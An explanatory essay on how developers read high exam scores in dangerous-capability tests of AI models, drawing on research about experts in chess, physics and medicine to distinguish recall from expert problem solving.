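# Telling Recall from Expert Problem Solving in Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

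## What is the difference between knowing a field and being able to work in it?

Companies that build large language models test each new one for dangerous capabilities, mainly whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Many of these tests look like exams, and recent models outscore human specialists on several of them. But a person can know the facts of a field and still be poor at its work, a distinction psychologists have studied since the 1940s, and how to interpret a model's high score depends on that distinction.

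A routine laboratory procedure is enough to show the distinction. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers can stick to the ends of the stretch, then warms it again so that an enzyme can build the missing strands. Each round at best doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion, enough to show up as a bright band on a slab of gel. Students run this reaction every day, and quite often the gel comes out blank. An examiner could ask about it in several ways:

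- *Temperature.* At roughly what temperature does the usual enzyme work best? (About 72 °C.)
- *Blank control.* The gel is blank, and so is the lane for the control, a sample that has always worked before. What went wrong? (Probably something that all the tubes share, such as a spoiled ingredient or a wrong machine setting.)
- *Odd specimen.* The control gives a bright band and a new specimen gives none. The specimen's DNA is intact and there is plenty of it. Mixing some into the control tube does not spoil the control, so nothing in the specimen is blocking the enzyme. Letting the primers bind at a lower temperature changes nothing. The same primers have worked on every earlier specimen of the species. What should the student try next?

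The temperature question calls for recall, which means producing a fact or procedure that the solver learned in much the same form. The blank-control question also calls for recall, although it looks more practical. It is a troubleshooting question, a test item that describes a failed procedure and asks for the cause or the remedy. But laboratory guides print the answer, so someone who has studied one can give it without ever having used a pipette.

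The guide doesn't help with the odd specimen, because the clues have already ruled out its usual entries. The remaining explanations involve the specimen's own DNA sequence. It may have a mutation where a primer should bind, or extra DNA in the middle of the stretch, too much for the enzyme to copy in the time allowed. A good experimenter might give the enzyme several more minutes per round, which could produce a band if there is extra DNA but wouldn't help if the binding site is mutated. For a student who has never seen such a specimen, this is a novel case, meaning a problem whose solution cannot be found by matching it to a known example. A colleague who had the same trouble last spring will just remember the solution. Novelty therefore depends on the solver's history as well as on the question, which is a difficulty when the solver is a model trained on far more text than any biologist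 has read.

Expert performance means reliably superior results on the tasks that make up the work of a field, so one good answer about an odd specimen does not make someone an expert. Most of those tasks are not novel. Experts recall a great deal, and they can also get a reaction to work on most days with the samples they have.

### How a score becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, and its results inform decisions about safeguards and release. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from testing whether a model can complete an impressive task. The evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials, while a lone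 novice has almost none, so the same model may help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one process for getting from test results to a decision. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings, to approximate what a determined misuser could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. The panel can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean probing by human experts, an outside assessment or a study in a real laboratory. If the model has reached that level, the panel also judges whether the planned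 safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision after receiving the panel's recommendation.

The panel considers both the score and how sound the test was, so a score does not trigger anything by itself. The difference between recall and expert performance matters when the panel judges the test's soundness.

### The levels that developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower one concerns novices and known threats. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, help that the tools of 2021 could not have given them. Anthropic's equivalent is CB-1, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines as the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science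 degree to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

The upper thresholds concern new threats. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory tools. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing novel weapons now requires, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

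At High, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the levels in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model at Critical, a rating it received for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model with much heavier monitoring and security.

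Recall matters more at the threshold for known threats than at CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. A known threat has, by definition, been made before, and some of what a novice lacks may be in print, so a model with excellent recall and little else could conceivably be of real help. It is less clear how much that model would help when the work goes wrong. A novel threat has no finished answer to recall. CB-2 nearly defines expert performance, so an exam made up of recall questions, such as ones about temperatures, would be a poor test for it.

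Both lower levels also depend on uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that a model causes, measured against a comparison group without it. A model can answer every question about PCR correctly and give no uplift to people who would have found the same information with a search engine. Uplift depends just as much on the choice of task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the model group did.) It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Judging by the written results alone, a reader would expect much more uplift than the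 laboratory trial found.

### Why an exam score means something in people

Suppose a thousand biology students sit an exam made up entirely of questions like the one about temperature. The high scorers will, on the whole, be better than the low scorers at troubleshooting a blank gel, even though the exam didn't test that. Courses that teach the temperature also include lab work, and the students who stay longest learn more facts and see more failures. The score is a sign of skill because students usually gain factual knowledge and practical experience together.

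In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam can have good construct validity as a test of laboratory competence among students but poor construct validity among a group that learned the facts differently, such as language models. A model learns from textbooks, troubleshooting guides and forum posts by students with blank gels, but it has never run the reaction. It may have learned how to diagnose a failure, or only what diagnoses usually look like. Both kinds of model would get the same mark on the temperature question, and probably on the blank control as well.

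Even if a model learned a field's facts separately from the ability to work in it, it may still have some of that ability. Written biology includes a lot of reasoning about failed experiments, even if some practical know-how (tacit knowledge) was never written down. Developers also train models by rewarding them for results. OpenAI uses this method, called reinforcement learning, for its reasoning models and says it teaches them to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. In cybersecurity, this is close to the practice a human specialist gets because, as CSIS points out, models can work directly with code, terminals and networks. In biology, a model can reason about a failed reaction, but someone else has to run the next one. Exam scores are therefore probably a better guide to working ability in cybersecurity than in laboratory biology, though this is a guess based on how the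 two fields work, not a measurement.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm occurs when a high score leads a developer to treat a model as dangerous although it could not give the help in question. This mostly harms legitimate users. When Anthropic released its new model in June 2026, it kept the unrestricted form, Mythos 5, for vetted partners and gave the public Fable 5, the same model with filters on biology and other risky subjects. Anthropic said it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The filter screened users' requests, so its mistakes are not evidence that the capability tests were wrong, but they give some idea of how much caution can hinder working biologists.

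The opposite error is false reassurance, where the developer concludes that a model lacks an ability it has. The possible damage is far greater, since OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Poor testing can cause this error. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts keep turning up. Trusting a marking scheme too much can also cause it. On one of two long virology design tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable score and below the 0.81 of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points under the scheme. It did not believe that the model had become less capable.

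A subtler mistake is to discount a high score that was right. Anthropic had to decide how much to discount high scores when it considered whether Mythos 5 had CB-2 ability. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models and spent 16 hours on a plant-disease problem with the model's help. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, and graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, so the result is consistent with the model having closed the gap but doesn't rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Anthropic called the result the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability.

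Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, though it conceded that the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Reviewers had found few really new ideas in the model's work, and the model sometimes went ahead with plans after spotting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave two broader reasons for discounting good results: AI systems tend to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tests, and a model still needs a highly expert user to produce its best scientific work. Both reasons seem fair in general, but they don't show that this particular result was misleading, and Anthropic had no way to check in a laboratory before launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

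When the evidence is this mixed, the conclusion depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. For CB-1, Anthropic would count Mythos 5 as over the line, given its general strength, unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. OpenAI reasoned similarly about cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities. This rule makes false reassurance less likely but false alarms more likely. For CB-2, Anthropic left the model below the line despite strong signs that it had crossed it. That choice has the opposite effect, but Anthropic limited the possible damage by restricting the model's advanced biology abilities anyway.

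## What do experts see in a problem that novices miss?

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace scarce specialists, so it matters what specialists have that other educated people lack. Specialists might compare more possibilities and follow each one further. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had played chess for his country, examined this possibility in work he published in 1946. He gave players of different strengths a position, asked them to choose a move and recorded what they said as they thought aloud.

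De Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But the masters were very good at coming up with the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. By his account, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

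De Groot tested what chess players take in at a glance. He showed them a position from a real game for a few seconds, too little time to calculate much, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it. Masters put back nearly every piece, while weaker players put back about half. To check whether masters simply have better memories, Lemmens and Jongman later scattered the same pieces over the board at random, and most of the masters' advantage disappeared. They never published the experiment in full; Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, trace it to a footnote in Jongman's 1968 thesis.

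### How chunks work

William Chase and Herbert Simon ran the version of the experiment that became famous, published as *Perception in Chess* (1973). They tested only a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at boards with about 25 pieces for five seconds, then tried to reconstruct them from memory. On positions from real games, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. On scrambled boards, all three placed only two or three correctly, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner.

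The master complained that some of the game positions looked unreasonable, so Chase and Simon tried nine more from a book of chess puzzles. He got 81% of the pieces right. He recognized four of the positions, each within a second, and scored 83% on those and 79% on the other five, so having seen the exact position before made almost no difference. Nine positions and one player are thin evidence, but the result counts against the idea that the master was only recalling games he had studied.

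Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master remembers pieces in groups, or chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern stored in memory and recognized as one unit. ChessBase's *recognizing chess positions*, an article for players, gives the example of a king in the corner behind a bishop and some pawns. A master recognizes this ten-piece arrangement at a glance, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

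Short-term memory holds roughly five to nine items, and a chess master's is no bigger than anyone else's. If each item is a single piece, a player will remember only a handful of pieces. But according to the theory, an item can also be a label for a pattern that the player learned years ago and keeps in long-term memory, where space is not a problem. Five labels, each standing for a pattern of four or five pieces, cover 20 to 25 pieces. A scrambled board has few familiar patterns, so the master has to remember single pieces like everyone else.

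Chase and Simon identified where one chunk ended and the next began by timing how players placed the pieces. They first had the players copy a board that stayed in view, glancing back at it as often as they liked. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so when a player was working from memory, Chase and Simon treated any longer pause as a boundary between chunks. These boundaries made sense in chess terms. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to stand next to each other, defend each other or be of the same kind and color, while pieces on either side of a long pause were related in these ways little more often than chance would produce.

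The master's chunks were larger, at least at first. In middle-game positions, his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of his chunks were patterns that any serious player has seen hundreds of times, such as pawn chains and castled kings.

### From a pattern to a move

The theory explains skilled play, which takes more than remembering where the pieces stood, by adding that players store patterns together with what to do about them. Suppose a king is on the back row, shut in by three of its own pawns, with no rook or queen guarding that row. Club players learn early that a rook arriving there may give checkmate, so seeing the trapped king brings the rook move to mind, and they can then check whether anything would stop it. A beginner can see the same pieces but has no particular reason to think of that move.

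Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, describe how this would work over several moves. A recognized pattern acts as the "if" part of a rule, and the "then" part is a move or a plan. The player imagines making the move, and patterns in the resulting position suggest the next moves. So experts search ahead, but they look only at the few moves suggested by the patterns they recognize. This fits de Groot's finding that masters search no more than other players and still choose better moves.

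Chase and Simon thought that a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the experience accurately, because years of practice have replaced slow, conscious deduction with fast perception that the player probably cannot observe. Simon later argued more generally that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and the expert has an answer without knowing where it came from. On this view, a doctor's hunch about a patient comes from having seen many earlier patients, not from a special faculty. The hunch can still be wrong, because a familiar pattern can turn up in a case where the usual response is a mistake.

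Simon also thought that experts could in principle put into words the rules of thumb that guide a search. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has confirmed only part of this view. In systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, a trained network proposes steps and an exact check accepts or rejects the result. This is recognition followed by search, much as in the chess theory. But the network selects steps using millions of learned numbers, which nobody can restate as rules.

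### Sorting physics problems

A chess player can see the whole problem on the board, but in most fields a solver starts from a description and has to decide what kind of problem it describes and which features matter. The resulting internal picture of the problem is called a problem representation.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared how experts and novices picture physics problems. They typed 24 problems from a standard mechanics textbook on cards and asked people to group the problems by how they would solve them, without working out any answers. Eight of the people were advanced doctoral students in physics, and eight were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics.

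Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again, so the undergraduates were not sorting at random. They mostly grouped problems by the objects in them, and explained their piles with phrases like "blocks on inclined planes." The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law that would solve them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. They took about 45 seconds per problem on the first sort, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, presumably because working out which law applies takes longer than recognizing the objects.

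For a second study, Chi and colleagues used problems that looked alike but required different physical laws. In one pair, a man holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block, and he sinks to the ground as the block rises. The two problems are worded identically except for the question, which is the tension in the rope in one and the man's speed when he lands in the other.

Suppose that the man's mass is 80 kg and the block's is 60 kg, that he starts from rest 7 meters up, and that gravity is a round 10 m/s². The tension is a question about forces at one moment, so Newton's second law is the natural tool. Call the tension T and the acceleration a, which is the same for man and block because the rope joins them:

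- Man: 800 − T = 80a
- Block: T − 600 = 60a

Adding the two equations removes T and gives 200 = 140a, so a is about 1.43 m/s². Putting that back into the block's equation gives a tension of about 686 newtons.

Energy is the easier way to find the landing speed, because it only requires comparing the start and end of the fall. The man loses 80 × 10 × 7 = 5,600 joules of gravitational energy, and the block gains 60 × 10 × 7 = 4,200. The remaining 1,400 joules become the pair's energy of motion, which is half their combined mass times the speed squared. So ½ × 140 × v² = 1,400, and v is about 4.5 meters per second. This calculation doesn't need the tension. A solver could also get the speed from the acceleration. Chi and colleagues accepted that some of their problems could be solved in two ways, and they classified each of those under the law that gave the simpler solution.

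One undergraduate in this second study grouped four problems because there was "always a block of some mass hanging down," although two had to be solved with forces and two with energy. The same student gave another pile the expert-sounding label "Conservation of Energy," but its two problems only mentioned energy, and the main law needed for both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' classification on all but one of the twenty problems. A fourth-year physics student's sorting fell between these two, with piles such as "force problems that involve springs." Chi and colleagues reported only a few individuals' piles from this study, so the first study is better evidence for a general difference.

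### The same facts, stored differently

Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they knew about problems with an inclined plane. The novices, who were undergraduates, knew plenty of physics. They brought up the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the two kinds of friction, and one even mentioned conservation of energy.

The experts knew these things too, but they also knew which method to use when. One said, in effect, that if the plane is smooth you use conservation of energy, and if it isn't you have to count the work done by friction. When the researchers rewrote the interviews as if-then rules, none of the novices' rules contained an explicit method of solution, and some had no "then" part. One novice knew that it matters whether the block is at rest but didn't say what to do in that case.

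In another study, eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, and the novices had circled nearly all of those too. So the experts inferred more from the same words, rather than noticing words the novices had missed. For example, textbook problems don't say outright that they have a clear "before" and "after," but an expert would infer this from a phrase about a block dropped from a height, and it would suggest using energy to solve the problem.

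Later work supports the basic finding but makes the two groups less distinct. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, also found that experts relied mainly on underlying principles, but the experts did worse when surface features conflicted with those principles. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave sorting tasks to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They describe the ability to sort by principle as one of several proxies for problem-solving expertise. That description seems right, since a person could name the correct law for every problem and still get the algebra wrong.

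### Working forward and working backward

The way people picture a problem also affects the order in which they work through it. In *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (1980), Jill Larkin, Simon and two colleagues found that novices tended to work backward from the goal and experts forward from the givens.

On the landing-speed problem, a novice working backward starts with the unknown, v, and looks for a formula that contains it, such as v² = 2aX, where X is the height. The height is known but the acceleration, a, isn't, so the novice needs another formula with a in it, which brings in the forces and then the tension. When no more formulas are needed, the novice works back through them, putting in numbers, to find v. An expert starts from the masses and the height, works out the energy lost and gained, and uses them to find the speed.

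Working forward depends on recognizing the type of problem, although it can look like better reasoning. A solver can write many true equations for a mechanics problem, but most of them don't help. Only someone who already knows what kind of problem it is can pick the right one without looking at the goal. Working backward from the goal is a sensible method for people who don't recognize the problem, and experts presumably use it too when a problem is unfamiliar to them.

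The backward method can fail even when every formula in it is correct. Chi and colleagues describe a novice working on a problem about a block that falls on a spring and compresses it as far as it will go. The novice knew one formula for the force of gravity on the block and another for the force of a spring, and would have scored full marks on a test of them. Because both contained F, he set them equal. But the forces balance where the block is moving fastest, not where it stops. An expert working on the same problem thought of energy after reading that the block was dropped, and settled on it after reading about the spring's maximum compression.

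### How well has the theory held up?

The experts' advantage shrinks on scrambled boards, although textbooks said for years that it vanishes. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had used such boards and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would turn up less than twice in a thousand tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's original study. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect the effect on their own.

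Masters have only a slight advantage on scrambled boards. About 400 chess rating points separate a decent club player from someone close to master strength. With that gap, the stronger player correctly places about five more pieces on game positions, but only about one more on scrambled boards. Masters did not seem to be guessing more, since if anything they put fewer pieces on wrong squares.

Chunking theory can easily explain the extra piece. A player who knows a huge number of patterns will sometimes find one on a scrambled board by chance, just as someone with a large vocabulary will find more words in a random string of letters. So this correction to the famous result supports the theory and counts against the idea that masters simply have better memories.

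Other findings forced substantial changes to the theory. If everyone can hold the same number of labels in short-term memory, a master should recall bigger chunks but not more of them. Yet Chase and Simon's master also recalled more chunks, nearly 8 per middle-game board, compared with 5 or 6 for the other players. A few years later, Neil Charness gave players an unrelated task between seeing a board and rebuilding it. The task should have pushed the labels out of short-term memory, but the players' recall barely declined.

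Fernand Gobet and Simon responded by proposing template theory. In this theory, patterns that a chess player sees very often grow into templates, which are larger structures with a fixed core and some empty slots. The core might hold the ten or so pieces that usually stand in the same places after a particular opening, while the slots hold whatever varies from game to game. Because the template is already in long-term memory, the player can fill a slot quickly and still remember the details after an interruption.

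The theory also exists as a computer program, CHREST, so researchers can compare its predictions with people's scores. CHREST learns by scanning positions from master games, about 50,000 of them in the version that Gobet and Waters used. It sorts each pattern through a branching series of tests. If the stored version of the pattern lacks a detail, CHREST adds it, and if the two conflict, it creates a new branch. During a test, the program can hold only three items in short-term memory, and it needs two seconds to add a detail to a stored pattern and a quarter of a second to fill a slot. Simon and Gobet report that under these limits, a version with 300,000 stored nodes got 85% of the pieces right on game positions, compared with 90% for masters.

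CHUMP, an extension of CHREST, links patterns to moves and chooses its moves from those links alone, but it plays weak chess. Simon and Gobet attribute this to its lack of search, which their full theory includes. CHUMP may also have failed to link its patterns to the right moves. Either way, a program can remember positions nearly as well as masters do and still play much worse.

People can also depart from the usual link between memory and skill. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorize positions. Over fifteen sessions, their recall scores rose and their chunks grew. This practice gives no reason to expect that they could have beaten a club player who remembered just as much.

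### Is the memory just a by-product?

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang (1998) raised a more basic objection. A waiter who takes orders without a notepad has to remember them as part of the job. Vicente and Wang called rebuilding a chessboard after seeing it for five seconds a contrived task, because chess players practice winning rather than memorizing. They argued that theories of how people store and retrieve information could not explain why experts should be so good at something they never set out to learn.

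Their own account starts from the purpose of the game. A master sees that White is attacking on one side, which limits the tactics that make sense and therefore where the pieces are likely to be. The master can then work out much of the board from its meaning. On this account, experts have an advantage only if the material contains constraints that matter for the goal and they attend to them. The more such constraints there are, the larger the advantage can be.

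Simon and Gobet replied that chunking theory had always been consistent with all of this. In their account, players learn patterns in order to play, and those patterns also help them reconstruct a board from memory in experiments. Both sides agree that memory for positions is a by-product of skill, but they disagree about whether it comes from stored patterns or from an understanding of the game's purposes.

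Vicente and Wang proposed an experiment that could separate the two accounts. Ordinary scrambled boards still contain a normal set of pieces, with one king on each side, and a master might exploit that. If the experimenter also picked the pieces at random, no constraint would be left, and on their account the masters' advantage should be zero. Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players. Some boards lacked a king or had three knights of one color. Stronger players still remembered more, as template theory had predicted.

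This result counts against the strict form of Vicente and Wang's hypothesis, which predicts no advantage on such boards. Purpose may still matter on boards from real games, where the advantage is many times larger and both accounts predict it. Chase and Simon's own timing data suggest that their master may have seen more than small clusters of pieces, since the master sometimes grouped pieces that stood apart but were all aimed at the enemy king.

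### Why "recall or reasoning" is the wrong question

Research on experts shows that good reasoning depends partly on memory, so asking whether a language model reasons or merely recalls sets up a false choice. Simon and Chase estimated that a high level of skill in chess takes around ten years of practice and study, and much of what players gain in that time is memory. Players reason well partly because memory leaves them little to reason about. Even if a tester shows that a model relied heavily on what it had learned, the model may still be doing what experts do.

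Experts and novices in the physics studies both remembered the formulas, but they differed in how they got from the problem to the memory. The word "spring" reminded novices of the spring formula, while a clear before and after reminded experts of a method and the conditions under which it works. Recall in the narrow sense works only when a problem resembles one the solver has seen before. Memory organized by what to do can also help with a new problem whose parts are familiar.

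The same difference could arise with the blank gel. Someone who has memorized a troubleshooting guide may treat every blank gel as the same problem. An experienced biologist is more likely to check the control first. If the control also failed, the biologist would look for a shared cause, as they would if nothing grew in a set of culture dishes, even though dishes and gels look nothing alike. If the control worked, the specimen's lane would look just as blank, but the biologist would look for a different kind of cause.

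Testers can't tell these two people apart by asking a question worded like the guide. The right technical term in an answer is also weak evidence of expertise, as the undergraduate's pile marked "Conservation of Energy" shows. Questions that look alike but need different remedies, or look different but need the same one, would be more informative, and testers could give models sorting tasks made from such questions.

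A model that passed such a test might still be drawing on memory at every step. That would be no reason for a developer to discount the result when judging whether the model could help a novice with a known threat. Most difficulties in work that others have already done are familiar ones, and recognizing them is a large part of what the novice would otherwise need an expert to do.

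## Do people who know more facts perform better?

The undergraduates in the physics studies knew the formulas but often chose the wrong ones. However, they had studied mechanics for only about a semester, and knowledge and skill might still increase together over a whole career. Medicine is a good field for checking this, because doctors take many exams and their patients' records show how they work afterwards.

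### Good at one case, poor at the next

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka of Michigan State University tried to find out what good diagnosticians do differently. They asked doctors to think aloud while seeing actors who played patients. *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) reported the results. A group at McMaster University in Canada ran similar studies of doctors and students.

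Everyone worked in much the same way. Within a few minutes they had several possible diagnoses in mind, and they spent the rest of the visit looking for evidence for or against each one. As Norman (2005) summarizes in *Research in clinical reasoning*, the experts' early guesses were better, but the experts didn't make more of them or make them sooner. De Groot had found something similar in chess masters.

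Success on one case was also a poor guide to success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.2, a doctor who scores in the top half on one case has about a 56% chance of doing so on the next, compared with 50% by chance. Elstein named this content specificity, and many later writers call it case specificity.

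The usual explanation is that doctors have no general diagnostic skill that transfers from a heart case to a kidney case, so the result depends on what they know about the illness at hand. If so, the finding makes knowledge more important, but only knowledge of the specific illness, and we can learn very little about a doctor's ability from a single case.

If scores on any two cases correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an exam with k cases as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A reliability of 1 would mean that a second exam with different cases ranked everyone identically. A common minimum when careers depend on the result is 0.8, which takes 16 cases if r is 0.2 and 36 if r is 0.1.

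Doctors' performance is certainly uneven, but gaps in their knowledge of particular illnesses may explain only part of this. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analyzed three Canadian exams that 6,342 graduating medical students had taken. Each exam had about 35 short written cases, with one or more questions per case. If scores depended on knowing the illness, a student who knew it should have done well on every question about that case. Instead, about 80% of the error in the scores came from students doing unevenly on questions within the same case. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, suggest that some of the effect may be ordinary measurement error, because clinical skill is hard to measure precisely.

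### Students who remember more than doctors

After the search for a general reasoning skill failed, researchers adopted a memory test from chess research. They gave people half a page about a patient, took it away and asked what they remembered. In study after study, advanced students remembered more than experienced doctors, a result known as the intermediate effect. This was unexpected because chess masters remember positions from real games better than weaker players do.

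Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, tried to find the cause. They tested 120 people in Maastricht, the Netherlands: first-year health sciences students who stood in for laypeople, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and specialists in internal medicine with at least two years' experience. Everyone read the same 270-word case about a young man with an infected heart valve, for either 3.5 minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds. They then wrote down what they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained what was going wrong in the patient's body.

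Diagnoses got steadily more accurate with experience, but recall followed a different pattern. With the longest reading time, recall peaked among the medical students, and the specialists remembered less than even the laypeople. With only 30 seconds to read, the students' advantage disappeared, and the specialists and sixth-years remembered the most. Reading time strongly affected the students' recall but had little effect on the specialists'.

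The specialists had read carefully, but they wrote down conclusions in place of details, producing about five times as many summarizing statements as the sixth-year students. The words "septic condition" (roughly, a severe reaction to infection) covered 26 separate details of the text. To explain the illness, one fourth-year student wrote 42 linked statements that accounted for almost every symptom, while a specialist with eleven years' experience used ten.

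A second experiment suggests that doctors retain their scientific knowledge. Schmidt and Boshuizen asked people to say everything they knew about the disease before they read the case, and the specialists had more to say than the students. So the intermediate effect concerns memory for a patient's details, not knowledge of medicine. Specialists know more facts than students, but they use fewer of them openly when they can recognize the case.

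The evidence for the intermediate effect is mixed. The main experiment had only eight people for each combination of experience and reading time, and everyone read the same case. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (Van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1998) repeated most of the design with four cases and found that recall kept rising with expertise, through to the specialists. These specialists wrote more than those in the earlier experiment, and nobody could say why. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) then found the effect again in dentistry, where fifth-year students wrote more than the experts. Diagnostic accuracy rose with experience in all three studies, so it is the more reliable finding. The amount a person writes about a case seems to depend on what they think the task calls for.

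### Illness scripts

Schmidt and Boshuizen's explanation resembles chunking. A student works through a case step by step: bacteria enter the blood, settle on a valve, and damage it, and the damage produces a murmur. After a doctor has followed the same steps for many patients, the steps merge into a single idea such as "infected valve," which explains just as much and comes to mind at once. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation. The doctor still knows the details and can explain them if asked.

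Doctors also pick up something that medical schools teach only superficially, as Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus (1988), in *Transitory Stages In the Development of Medical Expertise*, point out: which people tend to get which diseases, and in what circumstances. Paul Feltovich, who had worked on the physics sorting study, and Howard Barrows proposed that all this knowledge ends up in illness scripts, which are mental outlines of how a disease typically goes. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* lists the three parts of a script. For the infected valve, they might be:

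- *Enabling conditions:* the patient injects drugs, or already had a damaged valve.
- *Fault:* bacteria are growing on the valve.
- *Consequences:* fever, a new murmur, and small clots that travel to other parts of the body.

As with a template in chess, the doctor fills in this patient's details, and notices anything that doesn't fit.

Every line of that script is also in a textbook, so a student could score full marks on its contents without having the script. Experience mostly adds speed, a sense of how common things are, and knowledge of which details matter. It also adds memories of particular patients. Norman describes an experiment in which trainee doctors learned to read heart tracings from examples, one of which showed a heart attack. For half of them, the heart-attack patient was a 55-year-old banker. Later, everyone saw an ambiguous tracing that showed a different problem, with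 notes that described the patient as a 55-year-old banker. The trainees who had seen the earlier banker got it right 23% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, because the patient's job, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, reminded them of the wrong case.

### Better exams

These findings were a problem for examiners, many of whom had used long simulated cases since the 1960s. In these cases, the candidate chose what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. The cases looked realistic, but final-year students and new doctors often outscored practicing physicians, because the marking rewarded thoroughness and experienced doctors went straight to the answer. (Mythos 5 similarly lost marks for skipping small steps.) Experts also disagreed about the best route through a case, and each case took so long that an exam could include only a few.

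In 1990 George Miller, an American medical educator, gave examiners a way to say what a test covers. He distinguished four levels, which for the infected valve might look like this:

- *Knows:* the candidate can list the symptoms.
- *Knows how:* given a patient on paper, the candidate can say what to do.
- *Shows how:* the candidate examines an actor or a volunteer while an examiner watches.
- *Does:* the candidate, now a doctor, catches the disease in a real patient on a busy afternoon.

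Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A written exam can't test anything above "knows how," so the practical question was how to test that level well.

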